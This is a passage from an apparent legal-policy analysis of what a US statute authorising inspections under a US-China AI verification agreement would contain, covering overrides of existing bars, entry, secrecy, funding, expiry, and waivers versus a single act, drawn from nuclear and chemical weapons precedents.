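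China then changed its policy in stages, joining the nonproliferation treaty in 1992, promising in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities without international safeguards, and issuing export control regulations in September 1997. Clinton cited the statements and regulations of 1996 and 1997 when he made the certifications on 12 January 1998, and he also reported that lifting the Tiananmen suspension was in the national interest (Clinton 1998, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). American reactor makers had lobbied hard for this, and Clinton was preparing for a summit with China. The waiting period ended on 18 March.

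Such conditions arguably worked, because China had much better export controls in 1998 than in 1985. The prospect of American reactors probably helped, though China had other reasons to join the treaty. But 13 years would be too long to wait for similar results with an AI agreement. By 1990 the nuclear agreement also depended on how China treated protesters, which was unrelated to whether American officials could inspect a reactor.

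The successor agreement took far less time. President Obama submitted it on 21 April 2015, and the review period ended on 31 July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the new text met all the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, so it could take effect and exports could go ahead unless Congress passed a law against it within 90 days of continuous session. Under the 1985 agreement, exports had to wait for a presidential certification. Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution disapproving the 2015 agreement, but the Senate did not act on it.

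The 2015 agreement also has a procedure that would be useful for monitoring equipment. The two governments keep lists of approved technologies and recipients, which they update every year. When one government authorises the transfer of a listed technology to a listed recipient, it only has to notify the other. The Commerce Department could treat sensors and inspection software the same way, so that engineers would not need a separate licence for each replacement part.

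### What an authorising act would contain

The main clause of the new law would override existing bars by specifying which ones stop applying, and to which activities. Congress often uses the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as it did in 1985 to keep exports to China blocked. Used alone, the phrase would invite disputes over whether Congress had meant to set aside, for example, the law on Restricted Data. A safer clause would name the provisions: the Wolf Amendment, section 1201, the limits on visits to weapons sites, the purchase bans, and the parts of export control and trade secrets law that restrict inspections. The clause would cover only the verification tasks listed in the agreement, so NASA would still need a certification to plan a Mars mission with China.

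To deal with yearly riders, the act also needs a sentence saying that a later law does not restrict verification unless it refers to this act. Congress put a similar instruction in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Such an instruction cannot bind a later Congress, but it guides courts when they interpret a later law that does not mention the subject. A one-line exception for verification in each rider would be more reliable.

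**Entry and penalties.** The act would need the consent and warrant procedure from the chemical weapons act, and a penalty for obstruction. Congress should define any new crime narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the chemical weapons act against a woman who spread chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor thumb burn. The Supreme Court held that the act did not cover her conduct. A loosely written AI law could lead to similar prosecutions of students who slightly exceeded a limit on the number of chips in one room.

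**Secrets.** The act implementing the agreement would need to expressly authorize officials to give China the number and location of company-owned chips, which would satisfy the Trade Secrets Act. The implementing act would also ban any other use of the information and let companies claim compensation for leaks. Compensation could be expensive because the weights of a leading AI model could be worth billions of dollars, compared with perhaps millions for a stolen chemical process.

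As under New START, the two governments would exchange lists of inspectors in advance. Each could object to a name without giving its reasons to a court, as the chemical weapons act already allows the President to do. The agreement or the act implementing it would protect inspectors from arrest, so that neither country could detain them during a dispute. This protection would also mean that the United States could expel but not prosecute an inspector it caught stealing.

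**Military sites.** For computers that hold weapons secrets, the act would allow measurement through an information barrier like those American and Russian engineers developed to check plutonium. Before installing one, the Secretary of Energy or Defense would certify that it disclosed no Restricted Data or other classified information beyond what the agreement required. A "no risk" standard would probably keep the devices out permanently. The 1985 wording, "designed to be effective", would be more workable because engineers can test whether an arrangement meets it.

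**Funding.** In the Additional Protocol act, Congress authorised "such sums as may be necessary", but agencies still needed yearly spending laws to get the money. Even a small item can lack long-term funding. According to a note to the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*, Congress let the FBI recover up to $2 million over two years for escorting chemical inspectors, and required it to explain how it would pay for the work afterwards. AI inspectors would need escorts nearly every day, and the sensors would need years of testing. Congress could reduce the risk of a funding gap by appropriating several years' money at once.

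**End date.** The override should expire when the agreement does. Presidents have claimed the power to leave agreements that Congress approved by statute. Mulligan cites a 2018 Justice Department opinion that President Trump could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement without asking Congress. Without an expiry clause, the authorising statute would remain in force after a President ended the halt, and Chinese visitors might keep an exemption that no longer served any purpose. The act could also suspend the override if China shut out American inspectors for more than a set period, such as 30 days. A fixed limit of ten years, the original term of New START, would make Congress review the arrangement.

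### One act or separate waivers

The President could try to collect waivers instead of seeking such an act. This is the better method for a first trial, because officials could start within months and Congress would learn from the trial before writing permanent rules. Waivers also leave each decision to people who know the particular danger. The Energy Department, for example, understands what a visitor might learn at Livermore better than any new AI office would.

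Waivers would be too fragile for a permanent inspection system. Suppose an inspection needs eight approvals and each has a 90% chance of coming through on time. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all eight on time is about 43%. The real figure should be higher, because officials who serve the same President will not decide independently. But each approval has its own test and deadline, and a new Secretary of Defense could stop inspections of military sites by reinterpreting section 1201. China would have little reason to open its own sites permanently in return for permissions that might lapse one at a time. Waivers also cannot supply warrants or money.

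Opponents of a single act would say it makes espionage easier. The existing laws overlap, so if a licensing officer misses a danger, a laboratory's security staff may still catch it. A broad override would remove several of these checks at once. China would almost certainly put intelligence officers among its inspectors, and American officials who wanted to save the agreement might hesitate to complain about them.

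Inspectors could steal trade secrets, and the chemical weapons act only partly guards against this. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, and the President must report to Congress each year on possible industrial espionage and claims of lost trade secrets. But Congress designed these protections for occasional visits. Most chemical plants receive at most one routine inspection a year, whereas Scher and colleagues expect AI inspectors to need continuing access. AI secrets are also easier to carry away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

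A narrow override would reduce the danger, because most of the restrictions it lifts are poorly suited to preventing theft during an inspection. The Wolf Amendment prevents a meeting whatever is said there, and section 889 may exclude a harmless sensor because the Huawei part inside it can read data packets. The act could replace these restrictions with rules about the visit. Inspectors would bring no phones or storage devices, the host would examine their instruments, and any equipment that had handled the data would stay in the building. The espionage laws would still apply to Americans who helped an inspector steal.

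These rules would not stop inspectors from picking up know-how, as Hecker believes Chinese scientists did at the weapons laboratories. Congress could limit this by rotating inspectors and leaving most of the routine work to sealed equipment. It could also require a yearly counterintelligence review of each site. The Additional Protocol act allows five years between reviews, but data centres replace their machines far more often than nuclear plants do, so a review could be out of date well before then.
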